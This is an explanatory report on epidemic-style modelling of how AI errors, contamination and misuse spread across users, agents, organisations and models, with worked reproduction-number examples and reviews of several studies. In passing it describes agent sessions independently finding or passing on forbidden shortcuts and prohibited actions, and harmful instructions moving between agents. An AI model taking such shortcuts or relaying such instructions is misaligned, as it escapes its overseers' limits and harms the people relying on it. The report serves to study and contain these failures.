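# Modelling how failures or misuse of a deployed AI system spread across users and organisations

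## What does it mean for an AI failure or misuse to spread?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with everything through which people use it: chat applications, agents (programs in which a model plans and acts through software tools), the companies that build on the model and the supplier that runs it. In ordinary speech, a failure "spreads" whenever the number of affected places grows. That number can grow for different reasons, so researchers who model spread need narrower terms, and they have taken most of them from epidemiology.

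Modellers represent the deployment as a network. Each node is a unit such as a user, an application, an organisation, a supplier or an agent session (a single run of an agent, with its own working context). A contact occurs when one node takes in content, state or a service from another. A case is a node that shows the failure or misuse under study, according to a rule the modeller sets in advance.

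### Three routes

Suppose an agent reads a contract with a 90-day notice period and reports it as 30 days. A second agent puts the 30-day figure in a draft letter, and a third copies it from the draft into a calendar. This is transmission, because each case causes the next through a contact. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of event, in which one agent asserts a false claim, others receive it, and some repeat it as true.

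Suppose the supplier ships a model update that misreads dates, and every customer's application starts to fail on the same morning. There may be thousands of cases, but none caused any other. This is common exposure, where many nodes fail together because they rely on the same source.

In a third situation, a user finds that a voice-cloning tool can copy a relative's voice convincingly enough for a scam call, and boasts about it on a forum. Some readers then try it themselves. Imitation of this kind is strictly a form of transmission, since one case causes another, but it deserves separate treatment because the misuse spreads from person to person, often where the tool's provider cannot observe it, and each person chooses whether to copy it.

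The remedy depends on how the failure or misuse spreads. Cutting the links between agents stops the wrong notice period from spreading but doesn't fix the faulty update. Rolling back the update fixes the problem for every customer at once. Deleting the forum post may come too late, because its readers remember what they read.

A rising number of cases seldom shows which route produced them. A supplier that releases a faulty update to 1% of its customers, then to 10%, then to all, will produce a curve that looks like contagion. Agents with the same task may also find the same forbidden shortcut independently. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) discuss reports of agents that converged on a shared message board, and note that the convergence alone cannot rule out explanations such as common task inputs and independent discovery. Their account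 distinguishes the first appearance of an unsafe strategy from its adoption by an agent that received it from elsewhere. To establish transmission, an investigator has to show that the recipient took in the content and would have behaved differently without it.

Modelling the network can reveal failures that simpler tests of each component miss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses these failures as "network effects", meaning consequences of how nodes and connections fit together. A system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across the network. For example, if a language model makes a text very slightly more biased each time it rewrites it, a test of one rewrite will find almost nothing wrong, but a text that has passed through a long chain of such models may be badly distorted. Similarly, the line whose failure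 is most likely to bring down a power grid need not be the largest or the most heavily loaded, so inspecting lines one at a time can miss it.

Hammond and colleagues also expect AI nodes to change the networks they join. The networks may grow larger because software is easy to copy, contacts may come faster because software acts quickly, and connections may become denser because general-purpose agents can deal with many kinds of partner. These arguments are based on analogy and the properties of software, not on measurements of deployed networks, but they explain why testing individual components is insufficient.

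### From epidemics to computer viruses

The mathematics goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), who asked in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* why an epidemic ends. They modelled one infected person entering a community where the disease passes by contact and each patient eventually recovers or dies. For any given rates of infection, recovery and death, there is a threshold population density, and an infected newcomer starts an epidemic only when the density is above it. The epidemic then grows until the density of unaffected people has fallen to roughly the threshold, and wanes, possibly with most of the population untouched. This showed that an epidemic can end without either of the usual explanations, which were that everyone susceptible had already caught the disease or that the germ had weakened.

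Near the threshold, a slight rise in density or infectivity can produce a large epidemic. Kermack and McKendrick thought this might account for big outbreaks "from very little apparent cause". They simplified heavily by assuming that everyone starts out equally susceptible and that a single infection confers complete immunity.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the approach to computer viruses in 1991, using directed graphs, in which arrows show which machines can infect which others. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) summarises the IBM laboratory's models. In these models, a machine is either infected or not. Each day an infected machine has some chance of infecting another (the virus's "birth rate") and some chance that its owner will discover and remove the virus (the "death rate"). Once the virus is removed, the machine can catch it again. If the birth rate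 exceeds the death rate, the virus may spread, though it may also die out early. Otherwise, it can cause only small outbreaks.

IBM compared these models with records of virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of DOS viruses then known had appeared in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold, and attributes the slower-than-exponential growth of others to people exchanging software mostly within local circles. Similarly, a laboratory demonstration that a harmful instruction can pass from one AI agent to another does not establish that the instruction is above the threshold.

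### The states of a node

Most epidemic models sort nodes into a few states and specify how quickly nodes move between them. The most common set is susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. These states might translate to an AI deployment as follows.

| State | User | Agent session | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Has not met the harmful use | Has not received the false claim | Does not yet rely on the faulty output |
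| Exposed | Has seen it, has not tried it | Has received the claim, has not asserted it | Has received the output, has not acted on it |
| Infectious | Practises it where others can see | Asserts, uses or passes on the claim as true | Sends results containing the fault to customers or partners |
| Recovered | Has given it up | Has rejected the claim and retains the correction | Has repaired the fault and warned recipients |

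The agent column follows Niu and colleagues, who assign each state from message records so they don't have to guess what an agent "believes". They call the last state "corrected". The other two columns are looser analogies, and a modeller would have to define each entry in observable terms before using it.

An exposed agent may read the claim, check it and reject it, whereas an exposed person in the standard disease model has already caught the infection and will become infectious after a delay. Exposure and adoption are therefore separate events for agents, and the adoption probability is the chance that an exposed node becomes a case. In the model of Niu and colleagues, an exposed agent adopts the claim at rate σ and rejects it at rate ν, so the adoption probability is σ/(σ + ν).

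Recovery is also less permanent for AI agents than in Kermack and McKendrick's model, which assumed permanent immunity. An agent resists a corrected claim only as long as it retains the correction, so Niu and colleagues return it to the susceptible state once the correction drops out of its context. Wu and colleagues likewise treat infection and recovery as changes within one session, which do not alter the underlying model's weights or guarantee lasting immunity. Earlier models of rumours among people made similar allowances. One that Niu and colleagues cite as a precedent divides people into those who have not heard the rumour, have received it, believe it or deny it, and moves them between these groups through correction and forgetting.

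Not every case is infectious, either. Someone who misuses a tool in private is a case, but other people can't copy misuse they don't see.

### Contacts, adoption and the reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes while few others are affected. In its simplest form it is a product:

R = contacts per case × adoption probability.

Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, define R for a disease in the same way, counting only contacts with nodes that are still susceptible. This excludes the neighbour from which a case caught the fault. The count covers the whole time a case stays infectious, so if contacts come at a steady rate, correcting agents in half the time halves R.

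If each agent passes its output to four susceptible others, and each recipient adopts an error with probability 0.2, then each case causes R = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new cases on average. One seed leads to an average of 0.8 cases in the first generation, 0.64 in the second and 0.512 in the third, and the expected total, including the seed, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases. Individual outbreaks vary widely in size. In 41% of them (0.8⁴), none of the four recipients adopts the error and the seed remains the only case, so a few long chains must raise the mean to five.

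*Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the same formula, 1/(1 − R), for the mean outbreak size of diseases that cannot sustain themselves among people. These diseases can still differ in how much harm they do, since the mean outbreak is about 1.1 cases at R = 0.1 and 10 at R = 0.9. Epidemiologists speak of "stuttering chains", which *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* describes as introductions from an outside source followed by some onward transmission and then certain extinction. If a thousand new errors arose in a deployment each day and spread at R = 0.8, there would be about 5,000 cases a day, even though R is below the threshold of 1.

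If the adoption probability rises to 0.3, R becomes 1.2, above the threshold of R = 1, and the sum above no longer converges. In a test of one agent, this change of ten percentage points might seem a modest decline, but in the network it means that an outbreak that was certain to die out can now grow large.

"Can" is the right word, because a single seed above the threshold will often fail by luck. Let Q be the probability that everything descending from one case eventually dies out. This happens if the case causes no new cases, or causes one whose line dies out, or two whose lines both do, and so on:

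Q = p₀ + p₁Q + p₂Q² + …

where p₀, p₁, p₂ are the probabilities of causing no, one or two new cases. The smallest non-negative solution is the answer. If R is 1 or less that solution is 1, and extinction is certain, apart from the degenerate situation in which every case causes exactly one other. If the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, the equation becomes Q = e^(R(Q − 1)). For a mean of 1.2, *The Branching Process*, an introduction to this mathematics for biologists, gives Q = 0.686. A lone seed dies out about 69% of the time.

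The 69% chance that spread dies out depends on how the number of new cases varies from case to case, as well as on the mean, R, which is 1.2 in each example here. If every case had exactly four susceptible contacts, the same equation would give about 60%. *The Branching Process* gives 83% for a geometric distribution, in which 45% of cases cause no further cases and a few cause many. Alexander and Day remark that the Poisson assumption usually fits data on real diseases poorly, so there is little reason to expect 69% to hold generally.

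Simulation gives similar results. Niu and colleagues ran their model 500 times at each of many settings on a network of 32 simulated agents, and counted a run as an outbreak when at least seven agents became infectious. Outbreaks occurred in 19.6% of runs in one setting with R = 1.2, and still occurred in 4.6% of runs at R = 0.64. In a small network, outbreaks become more likely over a range of R around the threshold, with no sudden jump at exactly 1.

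Repeated attempts also make it less likely that every outbreak will die out by chance. If ten seeds start independently at R = 1.2, under the Poisson assumption, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.686^10, or about 2%. This calculation depends on the lines being independent. *The Branching Process* gives the example of a bee colony with a thousand members but only one reproducing queen, whose chance of extinction is Q, the chance for a single line, rather than Q^1000. A thousand agent sessions that all read the same corrupted file similarly depend on one source, so deleting the file may end the whole outbreak.

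An outbreak that takes off need not reach everybody. Kermack and McKendrick derived an equation for an epidemic's final size. If the outbreak starts from a tiny seed, the affected share p satisfies 1 − p = e^(−Rp). At R = 1.2, p is about 31% of the population, assuming even mixing and lasting immunity. When there are different kinds of nodes, modellers replace the single product of contacts and adoption with a matrix.

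### What counts as a case

Every number above is a count of cases, so the definition of a case must be set before the modeller looks at the data. Loosening it afterwards can produce a larger R from the same events. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models errors passing along directed links between agents, follows a single "atomic deviation" that is incorrect by the task's own evaluation standard. This may be a factual error or a claim that the evidence given to the agents does not support. Niu and colleagues follow one false claim that an outsider can check. Wu and colleagues count a session as affected once it proposes or carries out a prohibited action. These are all reasonable choices, but they count different things, so values of R from different studies are not necessarily comparable.

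The definition also has to say who looks for cases and how hard they look. White and colleagues describe the response to the Michelangelo virus, which was due to destroy data on 6 March 1992. Alarming news coverage led people to buy anti-virus software, and in the two weeks before that date reports of virus incidents of every kind rose to unprecedented levels. People were finding infections that were already there, rather than new ones caused by a sudden spread, and in the following months reports fell below their earlier level. A company that switches on a new monitoring tool for its AI agents should expect a similar temporary rise in reported cases, even if the underlying problems are not spreading.

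A fault that comes in degrees is harder to handle. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles, had the language model GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles. After every rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The experiment was small and GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current systems.

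Suppose a modeller counts a text as a case once its accuracy drops below 80%. If each rewrite lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points, the text would become a case at the fourth rewrite. The model would then record three rewrites without a failure, one failure and four repetitions of it, even though all eight rewrites did the same amount of damage. It would also treat a text at 78% the same as one at 60%, and would show no benefit from a safeguard that halved the loss per rewrite if the text still fell below 80% a few rewrites later.

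The yes-or-no state is still useful because R, the threshold and the extinction probability, all described in the previous subsection, require countable cases. A sensible compromise is to repeat the calculation with several cut-offs. If R stays on the same side of 1 under all of them, the choice of cut-off matters little when judging whether an outbreak can grow. If R does not, the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

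## How is a deployment represented as a layered network?

Using a single reproduction number means treating all nodes and contacts alike, which is rarely accurate for a deployment. An error may pass from an agent to a shared file, then to a second agent and then to a client, and each step has its own number of contacts and adoption probability. Modellers therefore sort nodes or contacts into layers, record the connections in each layer, and then join the layers.

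A layered network consists of a set of nodes, a set of layers, a list of which nodes appear in which layers, and a list of links, each of which may stay inside a layer or cross between two. *Multilayer Networks* (Kivelä, Arenas and colleagues, 2013) proposes this general definition to cover similar structures for which researchers in different fields had invented more than twenty names. It gives the early example of diagrams from the 1930s that recorded six kinds of interaction among 14 people in one workplace.

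### From a list of nodes to a block matrix

The modeller begins by listing everything that could become a case or pass one on. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may have access to tools, memory and other services. A fault can enter through any of these, so a list of only agents will miss some routes.

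The next step is to sort the contacts. Five layers cover most of what the previous section described.

| Layer | Nodes | Contact within the layer | Contact with another layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Users and staff | A user shows a colleague a prompt | A user instructs an agent |
| Agent sessions | Single runs of an agent | One session sends its output to another | A session writes a note to shared memory |
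| Shared tools and memory | Files, databases, software tools | One database copies records from another | A session reads a stored note |
| Organisations | Companies and public bodies | A firm sends a report to a client | A firm buys access to a supplier's model |
| Models and suppliers | Trained models and the companies that run them | One supplier builds on another's model | A model update reaches the sessions that use it |

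The organisation layer matters even when the same kind of message travels inside a firm and between firms, because a firm can cut any link between its own agents but not those between a partner's agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority.

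A model does not need exactly five layers. One banking model has four, and the data-contamination model described below has two. A layer is worth splitting when its contacts have clearly different adoption probabilities, or when different people control them. Otherwise, an extra layer only adds quantities to estimate from interaction data.

For each layer, the modeller writes an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if the column's node can pass something to the row's node, and 0 if it can't. Kivelä and colleagues put sources in rows, but this report puts them in columns, which matches the next-generation matrix below. The choice does not affect the eigenvalues.

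Of the three agent sessions that handled the wrong notice period, a₁ reads contracts, a₂ drafts letters and a₃ fills in a calendar. The example also has two items of shared memory, the calendar file m₁ and a client summary m₂ that a program compiles from the calendar each night. Session a₁ checks the summary before it reads the next contract.

| Recipient (row), source (column) | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | m₁ | m₂ |
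|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| m₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Network scientists call this block matrix a supra-adjacency matrix. The three-by-three block at the top left represents the agent layer, and the two-by-two block at the bottom right represents the memory layer. The other two blocks hold the links between the layers. They are not square because the layers differ in size, which *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014) notes is possible in layered networks generally.

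Within the agent layer, an error that starts at a₁ stops at a₃, and within the memory layer, an error that starts at m₁ stops at m₂. In the joined matrix, the error that reaches a₃ continues into the calendar, then into the summary, and then back to a₁. Testing the agents and the memory separately would not reveal this loop.

Sometimes the same nodes belong in several layers. Two sessions may exchange messages and also edit the same document, so the modeller may put both in a message layer and an editing layer. Kivelä and colleagues give each session a copy in every layer where it appears and join the copies with what they call coupling edges. If N nodes appear in all L layers, the block matrix has NL rows and NL columns, as *Multilayer network science* (2025) explains. A model of spread has to treat coupling edges differently from contacts. A session that adopts a false claim from a message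 still holds it when it edits the document, so its copies change state together and count as one case.

Layers can also record time. If a₃ read the draft letter before a₂ put the error in it, the error could not have reached the calendar by that route, but the matrix above would still show a path. Kivelä and colleagues allow for this by defining a layer as a combination of attributes, such as "messages, Tuesday".

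### What disappears when the layers are merged

The block matrix still shows which layer each node and link belongs to, as long as the modeller keeps the labels. Merging the layers pools all contacts into one graph and discards the record of each contact's type.

Suppose an agent that has adopted an error sends it to four other agents, each of which adopts it with probability 0.2. The agent also writes the error to a shared memory, where a fifth agent reads it and adopts it with probability 0.9. Messages contribute 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 expected new cases and the memory contributes 0.9, so R = 1.7. Merging the two layers into one graph would give five contacts with an average adoption probability of 0.34, and the same R.

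The two versions give different values of R once the operator intervenes. If the operator shuts off the shared memory, the true R falls to 0.8, below the threshold, while the merged graph gives 4 × 0.34 = 1.36. If the operator instead blocks two of the four messages, the true R is 1.3, while the merged graph gives 1.02. An operator who relied on the merged graph would therefore block the messages and leave on the shared memory, which is the more dangerous route.

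Merging nodes can also add routes to the graph that do not exist in the deployment. Suppose a company has one agent that takes in a supplier's data and another that writes to customers, and the two never exchange anything. If the modeller merges both into one "company" node, the graph shows a path from the supplier to the customers. A simulation on that graph would produce outbreaks that cannot happen in the deployment.

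### The next-generation matrix

An adjacency matrix records which nodes can affect which others, but not how many cases to expect. Epidemiologists calculate expected cases with the next-generation matrix, K. Its entry in row i, column j is the expected number of new type-i cases that one type-j case causes while few nodes are affected. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that modellers need this matrix when groups differ in susceptibility, because they must then track new infections in each group separately. In a deployment, the types can be the layers, so five layers with thousands of nodes reduce to a five-by-five matrix. Each entry is again a number of contacts multiplied by an adoption probability.

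Let x be a column of numbers listing the current cases of each type. Then Kx lists the expected cases in the next generation, and K²x those in the generation after. For some mixes of cases, multiplying by K changes the total but not the proportions. Such a mix is an eigenvector of K, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. The largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, called the spectral radius, is the long-run growth factor per generation. *The Basic Reproduction Number for Petri Net Models* credits Diekmann and colleagues with the method that defines R as this number.

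Consider two companies whose agents sometimes exchange work. Within each company a case causes 0.8 new cases, as in the earlier example of four contacts at 0.2, and it causes c further cases at the other company:

K = [[0.8, c], [c, 0.8]]

If the two companies have equal numbers of cases, each case causes 0.8 + c new ones and the numbers stay equal, so 0.8 + c is an eigenvalue. The other eigenvalue is 0.8 − c, and c cannot be negative, so the spectral radius is 0.8 + c. Each company is below the threshold of 1 by itself, but the pair crosses it once c exceeds 0.2. If each case has one contact in the other company, with the same adoption probability of 0.2, then c is 0.2 and the pair is exactly at the threshold.

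At c = 0.3, one seed in the first company leads to an average of 0.8 cases there and 0.3 in the second company. The next averages are 0.73 in the first and 0.48 in the second, followed by about 0.73 and 0.60. The totals across both companies are 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, growing by 10% each time. Someone watching only the first company would see cases fall at first and might conclude the outbreak was ending.

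Coupling also makes outbreaks larger below the threshold. At c = 0.1 the spectral radius is 0.9, and the mean outbreak from one seed is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases, twice as many as without the link.

The direction of the links is just as important. If a case in the first company causes d cases in the second, and a case in the second causes c in the first, the spectral radius R is 0.8 + √(cd). When work flows only one way, c or d is zero and R stays at 0.8, however large the other is. The outbreak can still be large. With d = 0.5 and c = 0, a seed in the first company leads to 5 cases there on average. These cause 2.5 introductions into the second company, each of which leads to 5 cases, for a total of 17.5 across both companies. R shows whether an outbreak can sustain itself, but estimating its size requires the whole matrix.

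For infections that a node can catch repeatedly, *Epidemic spreading on interconnected networks* (Saumell-Mendiola, Serrano and Boguñá, 2012) proves the general result that the largest eigenvalue of two coupled networks always exceeds that of either network alone. If every node has the same number of contacts, the paper's condition for two identical networks reduces to the sum above, so spread persists when the within-network and between-network terms add up to more than 1. In simulations of paired networks with a million nodes each, including a case in which each network alone had an eigenvalue of 0.8, enough links between the networks kept the infection going.

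Fewer links were needed when the best-connected nodes in each network also carried most of the links to the other network. If a few busy agents handle most of the traffic between two companies, an average value of c will make the pair look safer than it is.

In *Epidemics on Interconnected Networks*, Dickison, Havlin and Stanley (2012) found that when two networks are weakly coupled, one can have an epidemic while the other does not. They studied infections that a node can catch only once. Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues found no such mixed state in their model, where nodes can be reinfected. A plausible reason is that a recurring infection has unlimited time to cross a weak link, while one that leaves immunity may die out before it crosses. If so, the outcome for AI agents would depend on how long they retain a correction.

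### Layers with different rules

K describes chance transmission, in which each case independently has some probability of causing others. Some layers of a deployment don't work this way. For example, an application that cannot run without its supplier's model is certain to fail if that model goes offline.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other, using the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity. Each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node fails if its partner fails, or if it loses its connection to the main cluster of working nodes in its own network. The modellers remove some nodes at random and trace the failures that follow. Lost power stations disable computers, which splits the computer network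 into pieces. Computers cut off from the main cluster then fail and disable more power stations, and this continues until no more nodes fail.

For two random networks, a working main cluster survives only if nodes have more than about 2.46 links each on average, compared with 1 for a single random network. The collapse is abrupt. According to the model's equations, about half the nodes still work just above this threshold and almost none work just below it. Hubs, which help a single network withstand random failures, offer less protection here because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner. The model assumes that every node has exactly one partner and no backup, so its numbers should not be applied directly to an AI deployment where, for example, applications can switch to a second supplier.

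A layer may also fail when demand exceeds a fixed capacity. Suppose a shared search tool can handle 100 requests a minute and serves ten agent sessions, each normally sending eight a minute. A faulty session keeps retrying and sends 15. The tool still works with one faulty session (87 requests) or two (94), but a third raises the total to 101, the tool fails, and all ten sessions stop. A single case causes no others by this route, so its entry in K is zero and R does not reflect the risk. Modellers with such a layer need to simulate several simultaneous cases as well as calculate the spectral radius.

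### A full example: contaminated data and models

Model collapse is the decline in quality and variety that occurs when language models train repeatedly on machine-generated text. Earlier formal work mostly studied a single chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) instead puts data collections (corpora) in one layer and AI models in another. Contamination passes from models to corpora when published model output enters a corpus, and from corpora to models when new models train on that corpus.

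Nodes in each layer are susceptible (clean), infected (contaminated) or recovered (cleaned). Susceptible corpora become contaminated at rate β_D multiplied by the share of models that are contaminated, and susceptible models at rate β_M multiplied by the share of corpora that are contaminated. Filtering cleans corpora at rate γ_D, and retraining cleans models at rate γ_M. Corpora fall out of use at rate μ_D and models at rate μ_M, while new, clean ones arrive. All the rates are per month. In the version Wang recommends, cleaned corpora and models gradually become susceptible again, which affects the later course of the outbreak but not R.

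Contamination never passes directly from corpus to corpus or from model to model, so the diagonal of K is zero. At Wang's baseline rates, with 250 corpora and 100 models, one contaminated model contaminates an average of 6.0 corpora before someone retrains or retires it. One contaminated corpus contaminates about 1.14 models. The spectral radius is the square root of the product of these two numbers, or 2.62. In terms of the rates, the sizes of the layers cancel out:

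R = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

The square root appears because a full circuit, from model to corpus to model, takes two generations. Counting only models as cases would make the circuit one generation and give 6.86. *The Failure of R 0* criticises the next-generation method for leaving such decisions to the modeller's judgement. Both values are above 1, so contamination can grow under either count, but it would be a mistake to compare 2.62 with an R from a model that counts generations differently.

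The formula also implies that cutting both β_D and β_M by 62% would bring the baseline to the threshold, while cutting only one of them would require an 85% reduction. The square root makes the necessary change in a single rate larger, although an appendix to Wang's paper states that it makes the change smaller.

Wang calculates R in three scenarios, with μ_D = 0.02 and μ_M = 0.03 throughout.

| Quantity | Optimistic | Baseline | Pessimistic |
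|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination of corpora, β_D | 0.201 | 0.216 | 0.231 |
| Cleaning of corpora, γ_D | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| Contamination of models, β_M | 0.240 | 0.340 | 0.380 |
| Retraining of models, γ_M | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Resulting R | 1.10 | 2.62 | 6.63 |

All three are above the threshold, but Wang calls them illustrative, and the inputs are weak. The estimate of β_D comes from six values for the share of web text that is AI-generated, the last of which (74%) is a projection. The cleaning rate γ_D is roughly the accuracy of AI-text detectors (about 85%) multiplied by a guessed share of platforms that use them (12%). No one has measured how often developers retrain contaminated models on clean data.

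The fit to the six figures is also loose. Wang converts their growth rate into β_D with a formula for a single population, but acknowledges that growth in the two-layer model depends on all the rates together. When the two-layer equations are solved at the baseline, early contamination doubles about every four months, whereas the figures double about every seven. The share of AI text would also rise if more people started using chatbots, even if no models were contaminated.

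Wang draws 7,168 combinations of rates from assumed ranges and measures how much of the variation in R involves each rate. The rate of cleaning data has the highest index (0.324), followed by β_D (0.280), γ_M (0.277) and β_M (0.204). The retirement rates have little effect. This ranking depends heavily on the assumed ranges. β_D and β_M have identical roles in the formula, so β_D ranks higher only because Wang lets it vary more widely, from 0.10 to 0.70 rather than from 0.15 to 0.70. R exceeds 1 in 98.2% of the combinations, but this share also depends on the ranges, so it does not estimate the probability that real contamination is above the threshold.

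The equations assume that every corpus is equally exposed to every model. Wang tests this assumption with an agent-based simulation of 100 corpora and 50 models, in which each possible pair is linked with probability 0.8. The simulated averages follow the equations closely, with about 97% of the variation explained in both layers. Agreement is generally worse with sparser links, and it falls to 29% when a fifth of the models have ten times the traffic of the others. This is a serious limitation, because a few models probably produce much of the AI text online. Because the simulation uses the same infection and recovery rules as the equations, it also cannot show that those rules are right.

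Wang's experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, come closer to testing the rules. Each generation trained on text from the previous generation, mixed in some runs with real text. After seven generations of purely synthetic text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, had risen from 33.5 to 126.9. With half the text synthetic, it rose only to 35.9. Drawing the synthetic text from five models instead of one made a slight difference when all the text was synthetic and no detectable difference when half of it was. The experiments therefore give little evidence that a network of models behaves differently from a single chain, although that expected difference was the reason for adding layers.

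Wang counts a corpus or model as infected once its synthetic share passes a cut-off, τ, high enough to "measurably degrade downstream quality". This definition has the same weakness as the accuracy cut-off in the earlier rewriting example, because it doesn't distinguish small effects from large ones. In the GPT-2 experiments, synthetic shares of 25% and 100% both had a measurable effect after seven generations, but the first raised perplexity by 0.93 relative to the clean control and the second by 93.

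Wang notes that τ does not appear in the formula for R. It still affects R through the rates, because a corpus passes a 5% cut-off sooner than a 50% one and is harder to bring back below 5%. The six figures behind β_D measure the share of web text that is synthetic, but the model needs the share of corpora above τ. If every corpus were a fair sample of a web that was 37% synthetic, all of them would be infected at a cut-off of 30% and none at a cut-off of 40%.

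## How do errors and unsafe behaviour pass from one AI agent to another?

Agents need links to check one another's answers, but each link can also carry a mistake. Niu and colleagues model this trade-off and give the conditions under which a network can have enough links for reliable voting but few enough to keep a false claim from multiplying.

### The claim-correction model

Agents move between the four states described earlier (susceptible, exposed, infectious and corrected) in six ways.

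| Change of state | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible to exposed | The agent receives the claim | Depends on how many infectious agents send to it |
| Exposed to infectious | It asserts, uses or passes on the claim as true | σ |
| Exposed to corrected | It rejects the claim before passing it on | ν |
| Infectious to corrected | It withdraws the claim | γ |
| Susceptible to corrected | It checks the facts before the claim arrives | α |
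| Corrected to susceptible | The correction drops out of its context | ω |

Agents check facts and lose corrections even when no claim is circulating, so the share of agents without a correction settles at s = ω/(α + ω), where α is the rate at which agents check facts and ω is the rate at which they lose corrections. If the two rates are equal, half the agents have no correction to protect them at any moment.

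The entry of the next-generation matrix for sender j and recipient i is

K_ij = s_i × σ_i/(σ_i + ν_i) × T_ij/γ_j

where T_ij is the rate at which an infectious agent j sends the claim to agent i. On average j stays infectious for a time 1/γ_j, so T_ij/γ_j is the expected number of exposures. The other two factors are the chance that i holds no correction and its adoption probability.

R is the spectral radius of this matrix. If all agents are alike and each has k neighbours, the formula reduces to

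R = qτk

where τ is the expected number of exposures per link during one infectious episode, and q is the chance that an exposure produces a new case. Niu and colleagues call q the effective susceptibility. It equals the adoption probability when no agent checks in advance.

### Enough links to vote, few enough to contain an error

For the voting calculation, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent has one private signal about the right answer, such as its own reading of a document, and receives one more from each neighbour. Each signal is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The agent takes the majority answer and breaks ties at random.

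If each signal is right 65% of the time (p = 0.65), a majority of three is right about 72% of the time, a majority of nine 83%, a majority of fifteen 88.7% and a majority of seventeen 90.1%. Adding a sixteenth signal to fifteen doesn't improve accuracy, because it can at most turn a one-vote majority into a tie. An agent that must be right 90% of the time therefore needs 17 signals, its own and those of 16 neighbours.

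Suppose there are 32 such agents and τ is 0.12. With 16 neighbours each, R = q × 0.12 × 16 = 1.92q, which reaches 1 when q is 0.52. If q is any higher, no arrangement of two-way links meets both requirements.

Distributing the links unevenly doesn't lower R. R is proportional to the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix, which in a network of two-way links is never smaller than the average number of links per agent. If every agent has at least 16 links, the average is at least 16, so R is at least 1.92q. A network in which every agent has exactly 16 links has this minimum R, and any extra links raise it.

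Niu and colleagues compare three values of q.

| Effective susceptibility, q | R with 16 neighbours | R with all 31 neighbours | Numbers of neighbours that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

In the last row, the designer has to change something other than the links. If no agent checks in advance, correcting infectious agents 28% faster or making exposed agents reject the claim 84% faster would bring R down to 1. Having agents start checking in advance, at 28% of the rate at which they lose corrections, would also bring R down to 1. The designer could instead accept less accuracy. A target of 85% takes only 11 signals, and with ten neighbours R is 0.8.

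All these inputs are illustrative. Niu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of 0.65 or the exposure of 0.12 in a working system, so the example shows how the two requirements interact but is not evidence that 16 neighbours is a good number in practice.

### When a sender has a fixed budget

The formula R = qτk keeps τ the same as neighbours are added, so each extra neighbour adds exposure. Keeping τ fixed is reasonable for a message posted in a channel that every neighbour reads, but less so for an agent that can make only a few calls before its task ends.

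Niu and colleagues therefore also consider a sender with a fixed budget of b exposures per infectious episode, divided equally among its recipients. Each of k recipients gets b/k exposures, so

R = q × (b/k) × k = qb

and the number of neighbours cancels out. The result also holds for uneven networks and one-way links, provided that all agents are equally susceptible and each has at least one recipient. Every column of K then adds up to qb, so a case causes the same expected number of new cases wherever it is in the network.

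With q = 2/3 and b = 1.8, R is 1.2 whether agents have eight neighbours or thirty, so removing some links would not bring this network below the threshold. Adding links would not raise R, but it might not improve the vote either. The voting calculation assumes that a signal arrives from every neighbour, and if correct signals draw on the same limited budget, an agent with more neighbours will hear less from each.

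Niu and colleagues' 21,000 simulation runs covered both arrangements. When exposure per link was fixed, outbreaks generally became more common as the number of neighbours grew. At q = 2/3, the share of runs with an outbreak rose from 26.6% with 16 neighbours to 58.4% with 30.

With a fixed budget and R = 1.2, this share still ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of neighbours. This is probably because R counts every exposure, including repeated messages to the same neighbour and messages back to the agent that supplied the claim, which rarely produce new cases.

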